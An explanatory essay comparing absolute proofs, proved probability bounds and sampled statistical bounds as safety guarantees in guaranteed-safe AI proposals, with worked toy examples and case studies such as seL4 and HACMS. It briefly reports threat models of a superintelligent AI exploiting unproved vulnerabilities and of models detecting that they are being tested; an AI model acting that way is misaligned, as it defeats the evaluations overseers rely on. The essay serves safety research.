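# Do sampled confidence bounds count as safety guarantees in guaranteed-safe AI proposals?

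## What is being compared: proofs, proved probability bounds and sampled bounds

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for deploying a powerful AI system only after its developer has produced a quantitative guarantee about the harm it may do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Society already holds aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices to demanding safety standards, and they expect some AI systems to become at least as safety-critical. They think AI developers' testing in 2024 did not come close to those standards, because testers can miss failures. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

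The guaranteed-safe AI approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions change its environment. A *safety specification* states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, often as a maximum probability of harm. A *verifier* uses the world model to check the system against the specification. For a self-driving car, the world model would contain the other road users, the road layout and the weather. The specification would be a set of ranked rules about collisions and lawful driving. The verifier would have to show that the car follows those rules in the modelled scenarios. The car's software can be an opaque neural network, as long as the verifier can still show this.

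Everything the verifier establishes is about the world model. Even if the verification contains no mistakes, the result can fail to hold in the world because of *model error*, meaning any difference between the model and the world that matters to the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues leave the form of the guarantee fairly open. Their abstract refers to an "auditable proof certificate", but their definition also includes a "probabilistic bound, asymptotic guarantee, or other comparable assurance", and a footnote to the formal version allows a verifier that uses random numbers. So a developer could simulate the world model a few billion times, see no catastrophe, and report with 99.9% confidence that the probability of catastrophe is below one in a billion. People who agree on all the mathematics still disagree about whether to call this a guarantee.

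### Three kinds of result

A *run* is one simulated history of the system in the world model, and it fails if it violates the specification. The *failure probability*, p, is the true probability, within the world model, that a run fails. The verifier's task is to bound p, which is unknown at the outset.

An *absolute proof* shows that no run can violate the specification. A *proved bound* is weaker, showing that the probability p that a run violates the specification is at most some number ε, the *risk bound*. It is also deduced from the model, so if the deduction is correct, the bound is true of the model. A *sampled bound* is the same inequality, p ≤ ε, inferred from random runs. Those runs can be unrepresentative, so a sampled bound also has an *error chance* δ, the maximum probability that the sampling procedure reports a false bound. The confidence level is 1 − δ.

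ε is the probability that the AI system behaves badly in the model, while δ is the probability that the tester happens to draw misleading runs. They are easy to confuse because both are small probabilities of something bad.

A toy world model illustrates the differences. A controlled quantity x starts at 0. At each step it rises by 1 with probability q = 0.1 and otherwise falls by 1 (it may go below zero), and reaching 10 is a catastrophe. No absolute proof of safety exists for this system, because x could rise ten times in a row from the start, with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. However, a certificate short enough to check by hand proves that the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most 9⁻¹⁰, about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. A sampled bound is also available, and most of what follows covers what it requires and how much it is worth.

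### Computing the probability or sampling it

Model checking means automatically checking whether a model of a system satisfies a formal property. There are two broad ways to do this for models with randomness.

Exhaustive probabilistic model checking accounts for every state the model can reach. For the toy system over 1,000 steps, a program would list the probability that x stands at each position from −1,000 to 10 and update the list a thousand times. This takes about a million small sums, which a laptop can do almost instantly, and it gives the probability of catastrophe rather than an estimate of it. The result is a proved bound as long as the program controls its numerical errors, which can be large. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) note in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that the usual stopping rule of one standard algorithm could produce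 arbitrarily wrong answers, a fault that researchers have since repaired in many settings.

Statistical model checking tests the property by random simulation and statistical inference. In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons proposed a procedure that needs only the ability to generate runs from the model. They wrote that "we cannot guarantee that our verification procedure always produces the correct answer", but they could cap the probability of rejecting a true property and the probability of accepting a false one. A few pages later they call these caps "guarantees", so the word has been ambiguous since the method was introduced.

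People use sampling because larger models can have too many states to compute the answer exactly, as a laptop can for the toy example. In *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004) compared their sampling tool with PRISM, an exhaustive model checker from the University of Birmingham. They tested both on the dining philosophers problem, in which n philosophers must share n forks without all getting stuck. With three philosophers, the model has 770 states, and PRISM took 0.4 seconds while sampling took 35 seconds. With 25 philosophers, it has about 10²⁴ states, and PRISM took 41 minutes while sampling took 9 minutes. PRISM ran out of memory at 30 philosophers, but the sampler, which stores only one path at a time, handled 100 in a little over two hours.

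The two tools delivered different kinds of result, however. The property was that if a philosopher is hungry, some philosopher will eventually eat *with probability one*. Hérault and colleagues set their sampler to estimate probabilities to within 0.01, so even if every sampled run satisfied the property, the result would not rule out the philosophers getting stuck in one run out of a hundred.

Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found the same trade-off across several case studies in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*. The exhaustive method needs almost no extra computation to give a more accurate answer, but memory limits the size of model it can handle. Sampling works on much larger models and quickly gives an uncertain answer, but removing the uncertainty takes a lot more computation. The world models that guaranteed-safe AI needs include people, machines and weather,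 and are far too large to enumerate. This is a practical reason to use sampling, but not a decisive one, because a proof need not enumerate states (the toy example's certificate doesn't).

### What a clean sample shows

Before sampling any runs, the tester has to decide when a run ends. If x has not reached 10 after 1,000 steps, it might still do so at step 1,010, so a finite run that hasn't reached 10 can't show that x never will. PRISM's sampling mode has a default limit of 10,000 steps per path and reports an error if the property is still undecided at that point, according to the manual page *Statistical Model Checking*. Hérault and colleagues prove that for properties of the "eventually this happens" type, a lower bound on the probability over a short horizon is also a lower bound over a longer one. This helps a tester show that a message is likely to arrive. It doesn't help show that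 a catastrophe is unlikely, because that requires an upper bound, and a longer horizon can raise the probability but not lower it.

For the toy system, cutting runs off after 1,000 steps makes no visible difference. On average x falls by 0.8 per step, so by then it is typically near −800 and extremely unlikely to return to 10. But this argument depends on analysing the model and could not be made from the runs alone.

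So let a run be 1,000 steps. The tester fixes a number of runs, n, in advance, and will report p ≤ ε only if all n are clean. The report can be false only if p is in fact greater than ε. In that case a single run is clean with probability 1 − p, which is less than 1 − ε, and n independent runs are all clean with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), that is at most e^(−εn). Keeping this at or below δ requires

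n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

If a million runs of the toy system produce no failures, as is almost certain, the sampled bound with δ = 10⁻³ is that p is at most 6.9 × 10⁻⁶, with 99.9% confidence. This bound is true, but about 24,000 times looser than the proved bound.

Lowering ε to 10⁻⁹ at the same confidence takes about 6.9 billion clean runs. If a regulator wants the error chance δ cut from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the number of runs only triples, to 20.7 billion, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. If the regulator instead wants a risk bound ten times smaller at the original confidence, the number rises tenfold, to 69 billion. How long 6.9 billion runs take depends on the model. At a million runs a second, they take just under two hours. If each run of a detailed world model takes one second of machine time, they take about 219 machine-years.

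In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) train neural-network controllers for simulated robots and test them on random scenarios. They feed any scenario in which a controller breaks its specification back into training, and stop when the statistical test finds none. They can then say with confidence at least 1 − δ that a violation has probability at most ε, which is a sampled bound. They call this statement a "certificate" and the controllers "formally verified", and they write that their humanoid robot "never falls regardless of its initial state". But the theorem they rely on allows violations with probability up to ε, and even that bound can be wrong if the sample was unlucky. In the stricter sense, a certificate is a mathematical object that lets a simple program check a proved bound without repeating the search for it. An auditor given a count of clean runs has to trust the count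 or repeat the runs.

### When some runs fail

The clean-sample rule can fail to show that a system meets the target even when it does. In the toy example, the true failure probability is about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, well below the target of 10⁻⁹. Yet 6.9 billion runs would contain two failures on average, and would contain none only about one time in seven, so the developer would usually be unable to show that the system meets the target. The error chance δ doesn't limit this kind of error, only the chance of reporting that a system meets the target when it doesn't.

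Two standard methods handle samples with failures in them. The simpler is the Okamoto bound, from 1959. Let p̂ be the share of runs that failed. The probability that p̂ lies further than w from p is at most 2e^(−2nw²), whatever p is, so an interval of half-width w around p̂ needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2w²)

runs. For a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence this comes to 18,445. The formula has the same soft dependence on δ as before, but w now enters squared. Hérault and colleagues, who used a looser version of the bound that asks for eight times as many runs, felt the difference directly: they could afford an error chance of 10⁻¹⁰, but settled for a half-width of 10⁻² to keep the running time down. At the scale of catastrophes the square is ruinous. A half-width of 10⁻⁹ with δ = 10⁻³ would take 3.8 × 10¹⁸ runs, some 550 million times what the clean-sample rule asks for.

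The Clopper–Pearson interval makes better use of the data than Okamoto's method, and Budde and colleagues recommend it instead. Only the interval's upper end matters for a safety claim, so the whole error probability δ can be assigned to it. After k failures in n runs, the upper bound is then the value of p at which the probability of seeing at most k failures equals δ. With k = 0 this becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which is the clean-sample rule. For the half-width of 0.01, the method needs at most 9,701 runs, the number required when about half of them fail. When the failure rate is near 0 or 1, the same number of runs gives a much narrower interval.

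The gain is large on the toy system. If the tester commits in advance to 20.7 billion runs, about six should fail. If exactly six do, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at 99.9% confidence is 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which supports p ≤ 10⁻⁹ despite six simulated catastrophes. This inference is statistically valid, though some readers will find it uncomfortable. The result is also better than a smaller sample with no failures would give.

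### What makes a statistical method sound

All of this assumes that the stated confidence is accurate. The test is *coverage*, the fraction of reported intervals that would contain the true p if the whole experiment were repeated many times with fresh runs. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its coverage is at least the stated confidence level, 1 − δ, for every possible value of p. *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) interprets a confidence level of 0.99 to mean that a user should expect at most one wrong verdict in a hundred uses.

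The stated confidence level must hold for every p, but many familiar methods reach it only on average over all values of p and do badly for some of them. The textbook interval (the Wald interval) takes p̂ plus or minus a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If no run fails, p̂ is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0. If a tester repeated an experiment of a million runs of the toy system and computed a "95%" Wald interval each time, only about three intervals in ten thousand would contain the true p. This approximation breaks down when p is close to zero, as it is for rare catastrophes, and several model-checking tools use approximations of this sort. The Okamoto and Clopper–Pearson methods do reach the stated level for every p.

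Clopper–Pearson intervals are sound when the sample size is chosen beforehand. Budde and colleagues show that if a tester recomputes the interval after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough, coverage can drop below the stated level. A cruder version of the same mistake is to discard any sample that contains a failure and start again. If a system's failure probability per run is just above 10⁻⁹, a batch of 6.9 billion runs has about one chance in a thousand of containing no failures. A developer who tries a thousand batches therefore has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure-free batch to publish, and readers could not tell from that batch that others had been discarded. Because a sampled bound depends on the testing procedure as well as the system, anyone relying on it needs to know how the testing was done, including any unreported attempts.

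One legitimate way to look at the data as they come in is a sequential test due to the statistician Abraham Wald, which Younes and Simmons used. After each run, the test compares the probability of the results so far if p were a little above the threshold with their probability if p were a little below it, and it stops once the ratio is far enough from 1. It often decides early when p is far from the threshold, but if p lies in an *indifference region* around the threshold, there is no guarantee about which answer the test returns. *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) compares many tests of this general type, all of which aim to decide whether p is above or below a given value instead of estimating it. This form often suits a safety specification, which only requires the system to be below a ceiling, by any margin.

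Coverage also assumes that there is a single p to cover. World models with *nondeterminism*, meaning uncertainty expressed as a set of possibilities without probabilities, do not have one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour this way and requiring the verifier to check every behaviour in the set. A sampler cannot draw directly from such a set, because the model does not specify how often to draw each possibility. PRISM instead chooses among the possibilities uniformly at random and displays a warning.

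Suppose something in the toy system's environment can set q to either 0.1 or 0.2 at each step. If it chooses uniformly at random, the system behaves as if q = 0.15 and fails with probability about 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. In the worst case, q is always 0.2 and the failure probability is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 33 times higher. A sampled bound on the failure probability under uniform choice would therefore not bound the worst case, even if the statistics were flawless.

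### A car that drives a million miles

Dalrymple and colleagues give an informal example of a bound from testing. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles with no intervention by the test driver, they write, then "the failure rate probably is less than one in a million miles" in the same operating conditions. Under the clean-sample rule, "probably" here means a confidence level of about 63%. If each mile counts as a run, n is 10⁶ and ε is 10⁻⁶, so their product is 1 and the error chance is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. A car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time.

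At 95% confidence, the same million miles supports only a rate below three per million. To claim a rate below one per million, the car would need about three million clean miles at 95% confidence and about 6.9 million at 99.9%. The calculation also assumes that the miles are independent draws from conditions that don't change. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. The million miles would then no longer represent the traffic the car faces.

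## The view that only an absolute proof is good enough

The case for accepting only an absolute proof assumes an adversary smarter than anyone who built or tested the system. A million miles without a crash are decent evidence that a car is safe in ordinary traffic, but much weaker evidence that it is safe when somebody is trying to make it crash, because that person will look for situations the test miles left out. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that if a system has no proof of safety, a malicious superintelligent AI will very likely find its vulnerabilities and exploit them. But even such an AI can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

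They don't think other evidence can fill the gap, since an adversary can manipulate or manufacture it. They write that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof". By this standard, a count of runs without failures is just more evidence that the system under test may have helped produce.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is right for a fully described finite machine, since in principle one could check every state. But a proof can exist without anyone having found it, and the shortest one might be too long for any computer to write down. So a failed search for a proof doesn't show that a system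 is unsafe or how large the risk is.

### Proof-carrying code and the hardware that checks it

Their design has two main components. *Proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. *Provably compliant hardware* is a physical device that cannot violate its specification, such as a lock that opens only for the correct key or a graphics processor that runs only programs that come with a valid proof.

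An AI system, probably a neural network, first learns to do a task. People write the specification, with AI help. An AI then writes ordinary code for the task, along with a proof that the code meets the specification. A small program checks the proof before the hardware runs the code. The AI may write everything except the specification and the proof checker.

This works because proofs are much harder to find than to check. Finding one means searching through exponentially many strings of symbols, whereas the checker for the formal language MetaMath is about 300 lines of Python. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the code or understand its proof. This makes the proof a certificate in the strict sense, unlike a count of clean runs.

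Tegmark and Omohundro think the insides of language models are too messy to verify, so they want to move what a network has learned into conventional code and deploy that code instead of the network. This is stricter than the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows the deployed software to be opaque. Tegmark (2023) gave a small example in *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted its algorithm as a Python program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

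Two years later, in a talk with the same title, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems given a human's specification could write both the code and the proof 82% of the time in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Most of what people want from a powerful AI lacks the formal specifications that these tasks came with. The whole design depends on the truth of something like Tegmark's conjecture that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of what they know as verified code.

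### How near to certainty a guarantee has to be

Andrew Dickson, an opponent of the programme who doubts that anyone can build the world models it needs, also supports a very high standard. He argues that the threats people care about most call for guarantees at or near 100%. His example is a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. An estimate that it will produce a dangerous pathogen only 30% of the time, or even 1%, is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will, because a single pathogen may be enough for a disaster and some users will be trying to get one. Dickson has invited others to find a looser guarantee about an AI threat that would still be interesting.

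How much risk a percentage represents depends on what it covers. A 1% chance of failure over a machine's whole life is very different from a 1% chance on every order. If a system fails on one request in a million, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a million requests is 63%, as with the car that fails once per million miles. After five million requests it is over 99%. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports the same point from engineers at Amazon Web Services, who say that people have poor intuitions about "once in a million" events, which happen every second in systems of that size.

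A system that handles a billion requests a day will handle about 3.65 × 10¹² in ten years. To keep the chance of even one failure below 1%, the risk bound per request has to be about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Under the clean-sample rule, establishing that bound with 99.9% confidence takes 2.5 × 10¹⁵ runs. Those runs would take 80 years of machine time at a million runs per second, or 80 million years at one run per second.

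This is a serious problem for sampling, but it doesn't show that the bound has to be zero. With a proved bound of 10⁻²⁰ per request, the chance of any failure over the same ten years would be less than one in twenty million. Dickson can accept this, since he asks for certainty or something very close to it.

When an attacker chooses the requests, they are no longer independent draws. If one request in a million reliably makes the system fail, an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly and raise the failure rate from one in a million to 100%. I think this is the main argument for "never", and repetition alone is a weaker one.

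Even so, a nonzero bound can hold against an attacker if it covers every request the attacker might send and the only randomness is in things the attacker can't control. Someone guessing a random 128-bit key has one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ per guess. At a trillion guesses a second for a billion years, they would have about one chance in eleven billion of finding it. Tegmark and Omohundro's own hardware relies on cryptographic signatures, so its security rests partly on a bound of this kind. It also depends on unproved mathematical assumptions about how hard the signatures are to forge.

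### Proofs that have met attackers

The best-known success of absolute proof is the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that its C code does exactly what its specification says. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), this took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Later proofs showed that the kernel can stop one program from reading or changing another's data without authorisation. The firm Proofcraft has finished the last of these security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, according to the announcement *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

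The seL4 developers have always published their assumptions. Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and added "we prove everything else". Later work removed the compiler from this list for some processors. *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of Arm assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code, and the confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing leaks. The developers write there that "even with mathematical proof, there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

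The seL4 project knows of no functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but over the same period it has found small defects in every class of unverified code. In July 2026 the developers fixed a more serious bug, rated critical in seL4's release notes (2026), that let a program with enough authority crash the whole system. It affected all previous versions on certain 32-bit Arm processors, including verified configurations. The theorem remained true despite the bug because the proof assumed that cache maintenance worked correctly.

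DARPA, the US military's research agency, exposed this kind of software to professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). At the start, the attackers took over an ordinary quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote most of its software and proved that the new system had no memory errors, dropped malformed or unauthenticated messages, and would eventually deliver every valid message it received to the motor controller. The threat model excluded physical access and assumed correct hardware. The attackers had the source code and six weeks, but they failed to break in.

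Fisher and colleagues report that in the next phase, the attackers started with full administrator rights over an onboard Linux partition, which seL4 separated from the flight-critical software. After another six weeks, they still couldn't get out of the partition. When they launched an attack during a flight, they destroyed the unprotected camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

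The attackers' own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), credits the vehicles with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack. But it also lists vulnerabilities that remained at the end, all of which could exist even if every theorem proved about the vehicles was true. One aircraft could leave the area its geofence was meant to keep it in. The attackers also found a way to crash a ground vehicle into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its braking poorly. The final systems had weaknesses in communications security too, many aspects of which were outside the programme's scope.

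HACMS is good evidence that proofs can stop skilled human attackers who have weeks to try. It is weaker evidence that they can stop a superintelligent one. The fact that nobody broke in during six weeks is itself a test result, with the usual limits.

Verified software has since reached large commercial systems. Amazon Web Services made its Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart, generally available in June 2026, and InfoQ (2026) described it as the first formally verified isolation of its kind in a major public cloud. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes proofs that no unauthorised party can read or modify a virtual machine's private data. The proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware, and so far they cover only the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The confidentiality theorem in *Nitro Isolation Engine*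 also makes an exception for permitted releases of information. As with seL4, engineers designed this component to be small enough to verify, which is a much more limited task than verifying the behaviour of a general-purpose AI.

### Where "never" is unavailable

One can prove that a program never fails, or that a model never fails when its current state and input determine the next state. Such a proof is also possible for a nondeterministic model, as long as none of the allowed possibilities leads to failure. But if a model gives positive probability to some path to failure, one cannot prove that it never fails.

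Suppose that a controller in the toy system can lower q, the chance that x rises at each step. The failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ with q = 0.1, as before, 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ with q = 0.01, and about 10⁻³⁰ with q = 0.001. Ten rises in a row remain possible in every case, so a regulator who accepted only absolute proofs would have to reject all three controllers. The regulator would also have no reason to prefer the third to the first. If x would drift in the same way without any AI, the regulator would have to reject the option of not using one as well.

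Realistic models often give some probability to failure. An engineer who models wind gusts with a normal distribution gives some probability to gusts of any strength, including those that would break the aircraft. The engineer could cut the distribution off at some maximum and perhaps prove that the aircraft never breaks, but the proof would then assume that no stronger gust occurs, and that assumption could be wrong.

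Tegmark and Omohundro seem to accept much of this. Their list of open problems includes proofs that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits, and practical bounds on the error from treating a physical device as a computation. For sensors, they hope for "extremely high confidence". In his 2023 talk, Tegmark said that "trying is not enough" when defending against a superintelligent adversary, but the law he proposed would ban artificial general intelligence that lacked "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compared this to the ban on selling drugs without figures for their side effects. Drug companies estimate those figures from samples of patients in clinical trials.

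An absolutist can reply that a system whose safety depends on luck needs a better design. In the toy system, an engineer could fit a mechanical stop that prevents x from rising above 9, and the absolute proof would then take one line. If the stop fails one time in a million, the proof no longer applies, but the system's failure probability is only 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, about 890,000 times lower than without the stop. Looking for designs that permit an absolute proof can therefore be worthwhile even when the physical device doesn't fully meet the proof's assumptions.

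The other reply is to prove a weaker claim. A developer can prove absolutely that a lock's control logic opens it only for the correct key, but that proof doesn't cover whether a thief might guess or steal the key. Likewise, a developer might prove that a DNA synthesiser's software rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. This is much weaker than Dickson's "never produces a dangerous pathogen", but it would block some attacks completely. Heiser points out that nobody can prove that a specification has all the properties people expect of it, because those expectations are informal. Someone would still have to decide which pathogens belong on the synthesiser's list, and an attacker who knew the list could order a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

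## The view that a proved bound on the probability of harm is enough

A regulator who accepts only proofs that harm will never happen has to reject every controller for the toy system, even the one that fails once in 10³⁰ runs. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, would let a developer deploy a system that could do harm, as long as someone has proved that the probability of harm in the world model is below an agreed limit. Until early 2026 he directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government.

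### One bound for every starting condition

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, starts from two existing practices of AI developers. In an *evaluation*, testers put a finite set of questions to a model, sample its answers and estimate how often they are unsafe. If the rate is at most p%, the developer releases the model. In *red-teaming*, skilled users try to provoke unsafe answers, and the developer releases the model if they fail. Dalrymple objects to both because later users will do things the testers didn't, such as phrasing requests differently or building the model into larger programs that call it repeatedly. Testing can reveal definite problems, but testers who find none learn very little about questions they didn't ask. A newer difficulty is that a model may detect that it is being tested, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research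 Priorities* (2026) calls for evaluations that still work when this happens.

Dalrymple would prefer a condition of this form:

for every C in I, the probability that a run starting from C is unsafe is at most p%.

C is one set of initial conditions for the deployment, and I is the infinite family of all plausible ones. An evaluation can use the same p%, but the guarantee has to hold for every C in I.

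Testing enough samples is feasible here. The example limit in Dalrymple's thesis is 10⁻⁴, and under the clean-sample rule a tester needs about 69,000 clean runs to support that limit at 99.9% confidence. Sampling is ruled out because those runs support the bound only for one starting condition, or for an average over whatever mixture of conditions the tester drew from.

Suppose the toy system can start at any whole number from 0 to 6. Its chance of ever reaching 10 is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ from 0 and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ from 5, but 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ from 6, which is over the limit of 10⁻⁴. A tester who picks starting points uniformly at random would be estimating the average failure probability, which is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. The tester could correctly report that this average is below the limit even though the system breaks Dalrymple's condition. Testing each starting point separately solves this problem when there are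 only seven, but if there were infinitely many, some argument would have to cover the untested ones.

This objection counts against testing a limited set of conditions, but not against using random runs to estimate what happens from a given starting condition. A tester could search hard for the worst starting condition and then sample runs from it. Dalrymple later allowed methods of roughly this kind.

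However, he wants to use a world model differently. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said he wants a model that can settle questions like whether one can prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He said the model is "not a simulator", and called it a common misunderstanding to think that it gives you a "roll out", meaning a simulated history. The model would consist of explicit scientific assumptions that people can audit. The proof could be too complicated for anyone to follow, as long as a program can check it.

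### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple's example of a safety specification limits the harm that an AI controller adds:

P(someone comes to harm if the AI acts, and would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

To evaluate this, the world model first fixes every uncertain factor, including the weather and any breakdowns, and then simulates the history twice, once with the AI acting and once with it doing nothing. A person who is harmed in both simulations doesn't count against the AI.

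This avoids one absurd consequence of requiring "never", which is that a regulator would have to reject even the option of using no AI. Suppose x in the toy system rises with probability 0.1 at each step if nobody intervenes, and an AI controller lowers this to 0.01. Let each step draw a random number between 0 and 1, with x rising if the number is below 0.1 without the controller, or below 0.01 with it. Any draw that makes x rise with the controller also makes it rise without, so x is never higher with the controller. If the controlled system reaches 10, the uncontrolled one must have reached 10 by then too. The chance of catastrophe under the controller is 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, but the chance that the controller causes one is exactly zero. This specification therefore has an absolute proof, although "x never reaches 10" does not.

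The result depends on using the same random numbers in both histories. If the model drew new numbers for each, the controlled system could reach 10 when the uncontrolled one didn't. A specification of this type therefore requires a world model that represents what would have happened otherwise, as well as the probability of each outcome.

The formula also doesn't count harm prevented. An AI that saves a hundred people and injures one other person has caused harm by this definition. Dalrymple leaves the weighing to a separate step, in which groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks. They use the proved bounds to judge whether the expected benefits exceed the risks, and then decide whether to deploy. This gives him another reason to accept a bound above zero, because how much risk to run is a decision for society, and people can negotiate over a number but not over a requirement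 that harm never happen.

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, writes that "probably safe" isn't good enough for power grids, yet he holds up nuclear power as an example to follow, with its frequent requirement of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. These positions are consistent because he objects to a "probably" based on testing a tiny fraction of the possible scenarios, not to a probability that follows from the model.

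*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and others, makes the same distinction. Dickson wrote that advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate, and that claims about rough estimates would be much more reasonable. The reply calls this a false dichotomy. Besides absolute proofs and proved bounds (which it calls sound bounds), it describes a weaker kind of proof that shows only that a computation would converge on a correct bound if it ran long enough. At any given moment the estimate could be badly wrong, because the computation may have missed a whole region of possibilities.

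The reply doesn't list sampled bounds. A sampled bound would fall between a proved bound and a convergence proof, since it gives a definite number after finitely many runs, with a known limit on the chance that the bound is false. The wider field hasn't settled whether sampled bounds are enough either. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), to which Tegmark and Dalrymple both contributed, defines verification as providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. It also lists quantitative risk assessment as an important open area of research that could reduce the need for large safety margins. Both statements are compatible with requiring proved bounds or accepting sampled ones.

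### What happens when the bound is too loose

A proved bound can be true but too loose to be useful. If the best bound anyone can prove is 3% and the limit is 10⁻⁴, the real risk may be well within the limit, but the developer can't show it. The system then stays contained, and nobody benefits from it. A sampled bound can also be too loose, but it can be too low as well, in which case the developer may release a system that is more dangerous than reported. A correct proof can't understate the risk, at least within the model.

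Engineers can reduce the drawbacks of a loose bound by verifying safety over a shorter period. Dalrymple's thesis describes a design that pairs a high-performance controller with a cautious backup. Before each action, a verifier checks that the backup could still bring the system back to safety after it. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. The verifier only has to check a step or two ahead, which is much easier than proving that the high-performance controller is safe for years.

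When the short-term guarantees are bounds on the probability of harm, the bounds add up. Suppose an operator proves a fresh bound every hour for ten years, or 87,600 times. To keep the total risk below 10⁻⁴, the operator has to prove a bound of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ each hour. Shortening the horizon makes each proof easier to find but requires a much tighter bound.

### A certificate for the toy system

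The proof that the toy system reaches 10 with probability at most 9⁻¹⁰ fits in a few lines. It uses a function that assigns a danger score to each position:

V(x) = (1/9)^(10−x).

The score is 9⁻¹⁰ at the start, 1/9 at position 9, and 1 at the catastrophe. A step up multiplies it by 9 and a step down divides it by 9. So from any position, the expected score after the next step is

0.1 × 9V(x) + 0.9 × V(x)/9 = 0.9V(x) + 0.1V(x) = V(x).

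The score doesn't rise on average. A quantity that is never negative and never rises on average is called a nonnegative *supermartingale*. A gambler's money behaves this way if the odds are fair or unfavourable and the gambler can't borrow. By an inequality Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. V has to grow by a factor of 9¹⁰ to get from 9⁻¹⁰ to 1, so the chance that x ever reaches 10 is at most 9⁻¹⁰, or about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

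If each run stops when it reaches 10, the expected score after any number of steps is still 9⁻¹⁰. Runs that have reached 10 have a score of 1, and all the others have a score of at least 0. So the expected score is at least the probability of having reached 10, which therefore can't exceed 9⁻¹⁰. Because this holds for any number of steps, the certificate covers all time, whereas the sampler had to cut its runs off at 1,000 steps and needed a separate argument about what might happen later. The certificate also covers every start at or below 0, because V is no larger there than at 0.

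For this system the bound is exact. In runs that never reach 10, x drifts downwards for ever and the score shrinks towards 0, so the last step of the argument does not loosen the bound.

Establishing this bound by sampling at 99.9% confidence takes about 24 billion runs without a failure. Because the true failure probability equals the bound, a sample of that size would be free of failures only one time in a thousand.

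### Why checking is easier than finding

To accept this proof, a checker has to confirm that V is never negative, that it is at least 1 at the catastrophe, and that its expected value doesn't rise from any other position. As with proof-carrying code, it doesn't matter where V came from.

Finding V takes more thought. One might try functions of the form b^(x−10) for different values of b:

| b | Expected score after one step, as a multiple of the current score | Bound on the chance of ever reaching 10 |
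|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 (no information) |
| 2 | 0.65 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 0.83 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 9 | 1.00 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 1.09 | none: the score rises on average |

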